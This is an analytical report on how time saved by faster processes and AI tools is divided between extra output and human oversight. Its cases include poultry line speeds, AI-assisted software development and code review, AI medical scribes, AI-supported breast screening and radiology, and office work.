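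Unions have objected to faster lines mainly because of injuries to workers. Locals of the United Food and Commercial Workers sued over the poultry waivers in 2020. In 2022 FSIS responded by requiring plants with waivers to submit monthly safety data for a study, and the union later dropped the case.

The study, published in January 2025, found that the risk of muscle and joint disorders was not associated with the speed of the evisceration line, where workers and machines remove the birds' organs. The risk depended instead on how many pieces each worker handled per minute. A plant that speeds up its line by a quarter leaves that number unchanged if it also adds a quarter more workers at each station, but raises it if it adds nobody.

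The industry can therefore cite the study to point out that line speed itself did not predict injury, and unions can cite it to argue that a speed limit at least restrains the workload where plants are not required to hire more people. Similarly, a faster line does not necessarily mean that each bird is checked less carefully if the plant adds sorters in proportion.

In February 2026 FSIS proposed to let all chicken plants in the new system run at up to 175 birds a minute without waivers, and to raise the limit for turkeys from 55 to 60. Inspectors could still slow a line if a plant lost control of contamination or if they could not inspect each carcass properly. FSIS also proposed to stop requiring plants to declare each year that they monitor work-related conditions. It argues that it has no legal authority over the safety of company workers, which is the job of the Occupational Safety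 and Health Administration.

A companion proposal covers hogs, for which the traditional limit is 1,106 an hour. FSIS removed that limit in 2019 for plants that joined a similar inspection system, but a federal court struck down the change in 2021 because the agency had not considered worker safety. The new proposal would again exempt these plants from any fixed limit as long as they prevent contamination, and would let inspectors order them to slow down. The comment period for the poultry rule ended in April 2026. Neither appears to have become final by early December.

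FSIS also wants to define the maximum line speed as the speed at which an inspector can effectively examine the carcasses. This would stop a plant from running its line too fast for its inspector, but it would also strengthen the case for a faster line whenever inspection gets more efficient. The FDA similarly raised the slide limit when imagers made technicians faster. Neither agency's approach reserves any of the gain for examining each bird or slide for longer.

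In its middle estimate, FSIS assumes that 58 plants would speed up by 15 percent, although the rule would allow an increase of 25 percent for chickens. On that assumption, the net benefit would be $184 million a year.

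## Software development: output and code review after AI adoption

Most software companies decide for themselves how much checking to do when programming gets faster, because they face no regulatory limits like those on how many slides a technician may examine or how fast a poultry line may run. They also keep unusually good records, since the service that stores a company's code logs who wrote each change, who approved it and whether the reviewer commented.

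### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues obtained such records from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests per engineer that it merged, or accepted into its code, each month. It paid for AI tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

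He et al. compared each developer's output before and after that person first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already far more productive than the rest. Since developers started in different months, this is a staggered difference-in-differences design. It assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have changed as their colleagues' did. This is plausible because the adopters' output was not already rising in the months before they started.

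A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they began using AI and kept growing with use. By the more cautious estimate, AI had multiplied output by about 1.5 by April 2026. By a less strict estimate, output doubled after nine months of use. In raw numbers, the average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 43 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

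The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because two of the five estimation methods did not give statistically significant results.

This design covers only output. The figures on review are company-wide trends with no comparison group, so other changes at the company may have contributed to them.

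### How much of the new code people reviewed

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, more than the rise per developer, which implies that about 1.5 times as many people were writing code. The number of reviewers also rose 1.5-fold, so the ratio of reviewers to authors stayed roughly the same. The load on each reviewer doubled because each author produced twice as much.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written human comment, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent. The table converts these shares into totals by indexing the number of pull requests to 100 originally and 310 later.

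| Type of review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times |
| Human review with a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
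| Automated review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, so at least by this count, human oversight grew in absolute terms. But output grew more, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The table is approximate because the baselines may not match. He and colleagues measure volume against January to April 2025 but give no starting month for the review shares. If human review coverage had already fallen to 80 percent by early 2025, unreviewed changes would have risen fivefold instead of ninefold. The figure for commented reviews is the most sensitive to the choice of baseline. The share of merged pull requests with a commented review peaked at about 48 percent before the target was set, and measured from that peak, the number of commented reviews rose by only about a third.

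Dividing the table's growth by the 1.5-fold rise in reviewers implies that each reviewer, on average, commented on about as many changes as before and silently approved almost twice as many. As a rough check, individual records show that the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the median number of silent approvals doubled.

Human review coverage at the company fell by 21 percentage points, and 18 of those points came from reviews with comments rather than approvals without comment. A comment is an imperfect sign of care, since a reviewer can leave a trivial one or read closely and have nothing to add. But the changes also got longer, so reviewers had more to read in each one.

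Reviewers still examined AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labeled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a decision. The thinning of review affected the company's code as a whole.

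Before the surge, the slowest tenth of the company's code changes that received human review with comments took at least 63 hours from the first saved edit to the merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. But waiting times across all changes came back down, because fewer changes went through this kind of review. Late in the period, the company began to let AI review and approve some changes automatically.

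### What happened to quality

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed level, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the code 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging other changes. But they also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general, and the difference between the two increases was well within chance.

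These measures are coarse. The test for follow-up fixes does not distinguish fixes that repaired the previous change from unrelated ones. The share of changes that were reverted, or undone, is a poor guide to rare but serious failures. If serious incidents rose from one in a thousand changes before AI to two in a thousand afterward, that share would rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

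At the level of AI use developers had reached by April 2026, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times the earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the added output was real work, but developers may have been either clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing a larger number of new ones. He and colleagues also acknowledge that AI tools may describe the same work differently.

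The main figures on incidents come from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the company's data, which by May 2026 covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster.

This evidence is weak because the vendor's customers are not a random sample of companies, and the vendor benefits if managers worry about the things its product measures. A trend across customers also can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. Still, the evidence concerns the outcome that the better study has no data on, and it is a reason to be cautious about treating flat revert rates as reassuring.

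Surveys of developers' own productivity can't show whether AI gains go to more output or more oversight. In DORA's 2025 survey, 90 percent of respondents used AI, and most felt that it made them more productive. *Vibe Coding* notes that the survey appeared alongside Faros data showing a steep rise in review times. A programmer who finishes sooner may not notice that a colleague now waits longer for a review or reads less of the code.

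### Why reviewers struggle to keep up

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Kaia Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review load, and then surveyed a random sample of its staff in July and August 2026. The survey received 2,590 usable responses, a rate of 9 percent, so people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

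Among respondents who had worked before AI-written code arrived, 56 percent said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22 percent said it had become easier. The burden came from larger pull requests as well as higher volume, with 60 percent seeing oversized pull requests more often than before and 13 percent less often. Many respondents felt more pressure to review quickly, and 47 percent more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19 percent did so less often.

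Almost half of respondents said they more often encountered code authors who could not explain or justify a change, while about a quarter said they encountered them less often. Interviewees described asking why a piece of code was there and being told that the AI had put it there. The reviewer then has to work out what the code was intended to do, which used to be the author's job, so time saved in writing can create extra work in review.

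Code review did not get worse in every respect. Respondents less often saw descriptions that lacked necessary context, and they were evenly split on whether evidence of testing had become scarcer. Seventy-one percent said their reviews had shifted from small defects toward design and intent. If software now finds the small defects reliably, a reviewer can write fewer comments and still do more useful work. But some interviewees had moved to broader questions because they no longer had time to read the code line by line.

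Newman and colleagues tested four measures of AI use and exposure, and none was linked to less difficulty in keeping up with code review. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. Still, 82 percent of respondents had used AI for review themselves, and of those asked about its effects, 68 percent thought it had made their reviewing faster and 78 percent thought it had improved the quality of their reviews.

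The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, which would hide any reduction in their workload. One interviewee had built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. The tools also create work. More than half of respondents found that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and a similar share found them too wordy. Checking whether a comment is right also takes time. Faster reviews may not shorten the queue if colleagues respond by submitting more code.

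When asked which two practices had helped most, respondents most often chose having authors review their own work before submitting it (27 percent) and telling reviewers what a change was meant to do (26 percent). Writing down what experienced staff know about the code (19 percent) and encouragement from management to do reviews (16 percent) came next. These figures reflect opinions about usefulness, not measured effects. The ranking also favors common practices, because people could choose only from those they had used or seen. For example, 18 percent had seen a company block oversized pull requests, and more than half of them named it among the two most helpful practices.

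The two favorites return part of the checking to the author, whose time AI has saved. That may be more practical than asking reviewers to find more hours, though 34 percent of respondents said they had set aside more time for review. Fifty-seven percent said they had become more selective about what they looked at within a change. Some of the gain therefore does go to oversight, even as reviewers examine each line less closely.

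### How much of the extra code reaches users

Unreviewed code does little harm if nobody runs it, so it matters how much of the extra code written with AI is released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied this question by following more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting service GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared their output over the next 30 weeks.

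They separated autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, from agents that work alongside the developer and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows the effects about 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of edits, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
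| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent with all three kinds of AI tool combined. Developers may adopt a tool when they are starting a busy period and would commit more anyway, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23 percent, far less than the agents did.

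Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. On this reading, human checking has limited output. But a count of releases can understate what reaches users, because one release can contain many more changes than the last. How much checking limits output also depends on how a company works. At the company with the doubling target, every merged change goes live automatically, so there is no later stage for catching mistakes.

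The study's model also bears on how easily organizations can trade checking for writing. Its elasticity of substitution between AI-assisted output and later human effort is 0.25, which means that one is hard to replace with the other. If the same figure applied to writing and reviewing in the 40-change example, halving the writing time would cut review from 30 minutes per change to about 25. The team would make about 70 changes a week, and total review would rise from 20 to 30 hours.

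I would not rely on this estimate. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized, and they fitted it only to autocomplete. The company with the target behaved differently and avoided the review bottleneck by reducing the share of changes reviewed with comments, which fell by almost half as output per developer doubled.

The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. Much of the new software apparently has almost no users. That limits the harm from careless work in new apps, but not from careless changes to a product that thousands of businesses already use.

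### Open-source projects and their maintainers

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Development sped up after adoption, but only for about two months. Over the whole period after adoption, automated code checks produced about 30 percent more warnings than expected without Cursor, and a measure of code complexity was about 42 percent higher.

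Most of the extra warnings came from having more code, so the code was not necessarily worse than in other projects growing at the same rate. Complexity was about 9 percent higher even after adjusting for size. The Cursor study also estimates that doubling complexity cuts the code added the following month by about 65 percent. This resembles the capability trap, in which skipping upkeep now slows a team later. But the trap cannot fully explain why the speed gain vanished so soon, and some developers may just have stopped using the tool.

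A warning does not necessarily mean that an error got past review, and AI tools have improved a great deal since early 2025. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents and found no broad decline in quality. Bug fixes did not increase significantly. The average share of commits that touched tests rose only from 5.2 to 6.0 percent, and in the typical project it was zero both before and after. There was little sign that developers spent the time they saved on testing.

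The clearest case of experienced people doing more checking dates from the period after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, an early autocomplete tool. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's open-source projects in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with its projects in other languages. Core contributors reviewed 6.5 percent more and made 19 percent fewer commits of their own. The least active contributors made 43.5 percent more commits and 17.7 percent more pull requests.

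Oversight increased here, but it came from people other than those who had gained most from the tool. Reviews rose by less than the newcomers' pull requests, so oversight may not have kept pace with the new contributions, though the two figures describe different groups.

Easily generated AI output can also overwhelm the people who check for security problems. Xu and colleagues cite cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, which stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after its reviewers received a flood of AI-generated reports they couldn't act on.

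### Whether to keep human review

Newman and colleagues describe some organizations that have responded by removing people from code review and others that insist on human review. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and OpenAI has described building software with little or no human involvement. Guidelines from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and from Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, require a person to review every change. Google still has engineers approve its AI-generated code, which made up 75 percent of its new code in 2026, according to its chief executive.

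Researchers at Meta have described a system that automates review only for low-risk changes. This saves reviewers' attention for riskier changes, but no reviewer will see a dangerous change that the system misclassifies as low-risk.

The case for dropping human review is strongest where review has already become a formality. Approving half of all changes without comment takes time, may catch few problems, and lets everyone believe that somebody has checked the code. An automated reviewer can at least examine every line of every change without fatigue. Those who want to keep people involved answer that someone must be responsible for the result, and that people who only supervise may lose the skills they need to supervise well.

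Review also keeps people informed about the code. One interviewee called it the main way of knowing what was happening in the product, and so was reluctant to hand it over to an agent. A team that stops reading its code may not notice that it has lost understanding until something breaks that the AI cannot fix. But reading thousands of changes badly may not preserve much understanding either.

### Diluted oversight or a successful handover

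The results at the company with the doubling target fit two different accounts. In the first, the company diluted its oversight. It rewarded merged changes, which gave reviewers little reason to slow down, and it did not add reviewers fast enough to keep up. People commented on a much smaller share of changes, and the changes they reviewed were longer. Even if each change is as safe as before, three times as many changes bring three times as many errors. The flat quality measures rule out only harm that was both large and immediate.

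In the second account, the company shifted oversight to machines with no detectable loss. Some form of automated review covered 84 percent of changes, and people still reviewed two thirds of them. Software may have taken over the small corrections that used to make up much of human reviewers' comments. If those reviewers missed many defects, a tool that checks nearly every change could make the product safer. He et al. also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

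Human attention per change clearly fell, so the first account is right about that. The second is also right that no study has tied this fall to harm at the company. Whether the machines compensated for the lost attention depends on outcomes that He and colleagues could not observe.

Incidents would be the most direct evidence. The company would need to count failures that affected customers, grade their severity and trace each to the change that caused it. If changes without human review caused no more incidents than reviewed changes of similar risk, the handover would look sound. If they caused more, or if serious incidents rose faster than output, the dilution account would be much stronger. The comparison must adjust for risk because a sensible company sends its safest changes through the automated route.

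Researchers need to count security flaws separately, since a flaw can sit in working software for years without causing an incident. They could scan code from before and after the target with the same current tools, because a newer scanner would find more flaws even if the code had not become less secure. Specialists could then confirm the results.

The effect on maintenance would take longest to measure. The records end ten months after the company set its target, which is too soon to know what it will cost to change this code in 2028. A useful study would compare code that people reviewed closely with similar code that they didn't, measuring how long later repairs take and how often they fail. If AI agents can make those repairs cheaply, it may matter little that no employee understands the code. Otherwise, the company will have to pay people to learn what they used to learn during review.

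## Clinics and offices: where the minutes saved by AI go

A doctor who saves a minute per patient cannot see anyone else until those minutes add up to an appointment and someone schedules it, whereas a programmer who saves an hour can start on another change immediately. Time saved in medicine may therefore go to something other than more output. Hospital software logs how long clinicians spend on notes and how many patients they see, so researchers can check part of this without relying on people's memories.

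### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the note for the patient's file. The clinician should correct the draft before signing it.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) used logs from five US academic health systems to follow 8,581 clinicians, of whom 1,809 got access to an AI scribe. It compared adopters with their colleagues in a difference-in-differences design. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (10 percent) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall (3 percent). They had 0.49 more visits a week (1.7 percent). Their time in the system outside working hours did not change significantly.

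Adopters had extra visits only relative to their colleagues. In the unadjusted figures, adopters' visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8 a week, and their colleagues' fell slightly more. Adopters at four of the five sites had chosen to opt in, so they may differ from colleagues in ways the comparison doesn't account for. Only about a third of adopters used the scribe for at least half of their visits. Those who did saved 27.3 minutes of documentation and had one more visit a week.

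Documentation time fell by more than total time in the record system, so adopters apparently spent two or three more minutes on other work there. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that this could include checking notes for accuracy, following up on test results or answering patients' messages. The first two would count as oversight. But the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, and nobody recorded what the other work was.

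### How much of the saved time went to extra visits

The study supports a rough estimate:

*share of saved time = extra visits × minutes per visit ÷ documentation minutes saved*

Suppose a clinician sees patients for five eight-hour days a week and a visit takes 20 to 30 minutes. The scribe would then save 80 minutes a week, and 0.49 extra visits would take 10 to 15 of those minutes. Less than a fifth of the saved time would therefore go to seeing more patients.

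However, 28.2 visits of 20 to 30 minutes fill only 9 to 14 hours, less than two days. Since the saving is per scheduled hour, a clinician with a shorter schedule saves fewer minutes, and the same half a visit uses a larger share of the time saved.

| Scheduled patient time per week | Documentation minutes saved | Minutes of extra visits | Share of saved time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 80 | 10–15 | 12–18% |
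| 24 hours | 48 | 10–15 | 20–31% |
| Just enough for 28.2 visits | 19–28 | 10–15 | 52% |

The last row gives a single percentage because longer visits raise the time saved and the time spent in the same proportion. The middle row would fit a clinician with many empty slots or long appointments. Twenty-eight visits seem too few for five full days, so "under a fifth" is probably too low. The last row may also be too low, because each visit adds record work outside scheduled hours. Including that work at the adopters' average rate would raise the share to about three quarters. But the confidence interval for extra visits is 0.17 to 0.81, which alone would put the last row anywhere between 18 and 86 percent.

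Some groups also differed widely from the average. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes of documentation but had only 0.18 more visits a week, which could easily be chance. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved about as much, 27.6 minutes, and had 1.94 more visits. By the method in the last row, the first group put about 9 percent of its saved time into visits and the second about 110 percent. The second group may also have used time saved on other tasks, since its total time in the record system fell by 39 minutes.

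No one measured whether the remaining time went to checking. Rotenstein and colleagues say they did not assess how clinicians reallocated it. Some of it may have made clinicians' days less exhausting. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a multicenter survey, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe, and clinicians said they paid more attention to their patients. But Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the JAMA study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved are unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout. Having a draft to work from may make the job easier even when it takes nearly as long.

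### Why billing can rise faster than care

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, found a larger effect at the University of California, San Francisco, one of the five sites in the JAMA study. Physicians with a scribe had 0.80 more visits a week and billed 1.81 more relative value units, which US insurers use to set payment. UCSF reported these as increases of 2.8 percent and 5.8 percent, so billing grew about twice as fast as visits.

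A short, simple office visit is worth 1.30 units of physician work and a long, complex one 2.80. Which code a doctor can bill depends partly on what the note documents. A hurried doctor might discuss three chronic illnesses with a patient but write down only one. A scribe's draft would list all three and could justify a higher code for the same visit. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, say such omissions are common and that fuller coding is often legitimate. Doctors with more time might also take on harder cases. Insurers did not reject more claims at UCSF, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, and Holmgren and colleagues leave the question open.

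The biggest reported increase comes from *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, a July 2026 draft by Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin. They studied 1,868 physicians at one health network and found five to six more visits a month, plus about 35 more billing units. They describe the increase in units as about 21 percent, but 35 units is only 15 percent of the average they report. At the values above, six extra visits at the complex rate and three existing visits moved from the simple to the complex rate would add about 21 units. Procedures or other services would have to account for the rest.

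Aslim and colleagues argue that the higher codes reflect care that doctors actually gave, but they did not test this. Even if they are right, the doctors may have been giving the same care before and recording less of it. Billing units are therefore a poor measure of how much saved time went into treating patients.

### Whether clinicians check the drafts

A scribe also gives the clinician something new to check. *For the record*, a review of the research, cites a result in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the clinician has to notice that something is missing.

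At the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, physicians discarded the AI's note in about seven sessions out of ten. When they kept it, they left 80 to 90 percent of its text unchanged, and that share rose with experience. The increase could mean that doctors had learned to speak in a way that produces better drafts, or that they had started to skim the drafts. To find out which, someone would have to compare the signed notes with the recordings, which Dai and colleagues recommend doing as a random audit.

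In a European health system, 138,196 of 236,153 AI-generated notes had no recorded edits, according to *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*. The edit logs don't show whether clinicians signed those notes as they were, corrected them in another program or never used them.

Some of the time saved on typing may have gone to reading. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with AI. But in a comparison of each clinician's AI-assisted and ordinary notes, active editing took about as long, with medians of 19.2 and 18.4 minutes, respectively. Clinicians did finish their AI-assisted notes several hours earlier, apparently because they started sooner. They may have spent the saved typing time on checking the draft, or on the overhead of correcting mistakes they would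 not have made themselves.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

Breast screening gives much better evidence on errors. In most European programs two radiologists read every mammogram, and software can take over some of those readings. Researchers can then count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. Their number is medicine's closest measure of escaped errors, although some of these tumors were not yet visible at screening.

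The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. The AI software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and scored it to decide whether one or two radiologists would read it. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings with AI. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and was equally good at clearing healthy women.

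The trial's best estimate is a 12 percent fall in interval cancers, though it could not rule out a rise of up to 18 percent. Human readings per woman dropped by almost half, and no harm appeared. This is strong evidence that less human effort per case need not make screening less safe, at least when software directs the remaining effort to the riskier cases. Such randomized evidence is still scarce. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reviewed 26 studies and found that the more precise estimates of extra detection came from nonrandomized studies, where differences between the groups could explain the extra detection.

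A screening program can also use the same software to check more. In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues added AI after the usual two readers (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). If the AI flagged a mammogram that the readers had cleared, people looked again. The researchers then simulated replacing some second readings with the software. Ordinary double reading found 106 cancers among the 10,889 women.

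| Use of the software | Human readings | Cancers found | Women recalled for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check after two readers (live) | +6% | 117 | +11.3% |
| Replaces the second reader if it and the first both see nothing (simulated) | −37% | 106 | −12.2% |
| Both (simulated) | −31% | 117 | −0.8% |

In the first row, the gain goes to oversight, and in the second it goes to labor. The third row shows most of both, which suggests that the tradeoff is less sharp than in the 40-change example. The extra checks added little time because most took no more than 30 seconds.

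The simulations assume that radiologists would read just as well under the new arrangement. In the live test, they did not see the software's opinion until they had made their own decision, so the study offers little evidence on risk compensation. Radiologists did see the software's result in a German study of routine screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. They spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms that the software had labeled normal and 67 seconds on others. The label may have led them to pay less attention, or the mammograms labeled normal may simply have been easier to read.

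### What screening departments did with the time

Vejborg (2026), who heads Copenhagen's breast cancer screening program, described its main goal in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* as less work for radiologists at stable quality. AI replaced one of the two readers for about two thirds of women, which cut readings by a third. Cancer detection rose from 0.70 to 0.82 percent of women screened. A researcher on the project said in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* that radiologists could turn to high-risk mammograms and follow-up tests, but the published figures don't show how they spent the time saved.

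At a Stockholm hospital, radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog. In June 2023, the hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI. According to Nicholls in *One AI, one radiologist*, the head of breast radiology, Karin Dembrower, reported that the queues and out-of-hours work ended and that staff could focus more on women with a diagnosis. Recalls fell by 26 percent and cancer detection rose by 12 percent. So patients got faster results, and some of the gain went to staff as free time. This evidence comes from one manager, who also led the move to AI, but it is one of the few accounts of where the hours went.

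AI may free few hours in breast screening. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9 percent of the work of Norway's breast radiologists. Replacing one reader with AI everywhere would free 3.3 full-time positions out of about 71. Recalling more women could use up that time, because each recall takes a radiologist about an hour, compared with a minute for a reading. On their figures, the saving would disappear if the recall rate rose from 3.2 percent to about 4.9 percent. A program that set its software to be more cautious could unintentionally use all the time saved on follow-up tests.

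### Radiology reports

In general radiology, AI now drafts reports as well as looking for disease. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) tested such drafts in routine care at a 12-hospital system. Average time per X-ray fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had used AI and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the 11,980 AI-assisted reports, compared with 16 of an equal number of earlier reports.

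These results make a large drop in quality unlikely, but they are less informative about rare, serious misses. The data also date from 2023 and 2024, when the drafts needed a lot of editing. More recent systems seem to save more time. Carey reports in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* that a later study from the same university covered 52,230 CT scans and found a gain of nearly a quarter.

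As the drafts improve, radiologists may check them less. In a test with five radiologists, they approved a growing share of AI reports without revision as they got used to the system, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers interpreted this as growing confidence and called for studies of how it affects diagnosis. The same question applies to the doctors who accepted more and more of their scribes' text.

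Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam has rare data on volume. Using software that finds and measures lung nodules, its radiologists cut the median reporting time for a chest CT scan from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes, according to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*. The hospital did 19,190 of these scans in the year before and 20,133 in the year after. If total time moved with the median, it fell by about 10 percent, compared with 15 percent had the number of scans stayed constant. The extra scans therefore took up roughly 29 percent of the potential time savings. This rebound is best read as an upper limit on the effect of faster reporting, because demand for scans was probably growing anyway and the researchers did not study why the number rose. They also left the question of whether accuracy held up to future work.

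None of these studies tracked staffing, so they cannot show whether faster reporting led hospitals to hire fewer radiologists. They also did not count how often radiologists used the time saved to take a second look at a difficult scan.

### Office work

Offices rarely have measures comparable to visit counts or interval cancers, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, Danish chatbot users estimated that they saved about 3 percent of their working time, or roughly an hour a week, and most said they used it for other tasks. When Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to administrative records, they found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours.

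These findings are compatible because someone who saves an hour and fills it with other work has the same hours and pay as before. But the records can't confirm that the person saved any time. People may also overestimate their savings if they remember how quickly a draft appeared and forget how long they spent fixing it.

A field experiment avoids part of this problem. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, randomly gave some of 7,137 workers at 66 firms an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month experiment, workers who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no other change in the amount or mix of work. Workers seem to have taken part of the gain as free time, which matches the on-the-job leisure inferred from the Korean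 survey. Software logs don't record thinking, though, or work done on paper, such as reading a contract a second time.

*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) describes an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 employees, based on observing staff, following internal communication channels and conducting more than 40 interviews. Employees using AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into breaks and evenings, often without being asked. Product managers and designers started writing code, and engineers then had to review, correct and sometimes finish their colleagues' AI-assisted work.

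The engineers therefore did more checking because others produced more. Ranganathan and Ye did not measure whether each piece of work got as much attention as before, and they had no comparison group. They also studied a single enthusiastic technology firm, which is a poor guide to a typical office. Their evidence is strongest on how the extra work came about, which the surveys barely cover. People volunteered for each new task because it seemed small and feasible.

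### Schedules, pay and waiting patients

The effects differ partly because of who controls the schedule. Sixteen minutes over a clinic day comes to less than a minute per patient. None of the five health systems in the JAMA study required adopters to book more patients, and Rotenstein and colleagues think the added visits may have filled open slots. If a clinic shortened every appointment by a minute or two, it could use the same saving to fit in an extra visit each day. Managers could do this at any time, so results from the first few months of voluntary use may understate the later increase in visits. By contrast, a radiologist with a queue of scans, or an office worker with a chatbot, can use even half a minute for the next task without asking anyone.

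Pay probably matters too. At the network in Aslim and colleagues' draft paper, physicians typically earn a bonus based on their billing units, and their visits rose by about 1.3 a week, compared with 0.5 in the JAMA study. One would expect a larger rise there, because the bonus rewards extra visits and fuller notes but not time spent rereading a draft note. However, the two studies differ in other ways, and nobody has compared payment schemes directly. Insurers can also change the incentive. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began to pay for many complex visits at the next lower rate unless the notes clearly justified the code. If other insurers follow, clinics that came to depend on fuller coding will have more reason to add visits.

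Extra capacity can become output only if someone is waiting for the service. Breast screening programs invite a fixed group of women every two or three years, so faster reading does not create more mammograms, just as faster slide reading did not create more Pap tests. The gain has to go to shorter queues, other duties, fewer staff or better detection. Primary care clinicians in the United States saved more time than most but barely increased their visits, even though plenty of patients would like an earlier appointment. They may have kept the time for their existing patients or for themselves, or their schedules may have been full already, but the logs don't show which explanation is right.

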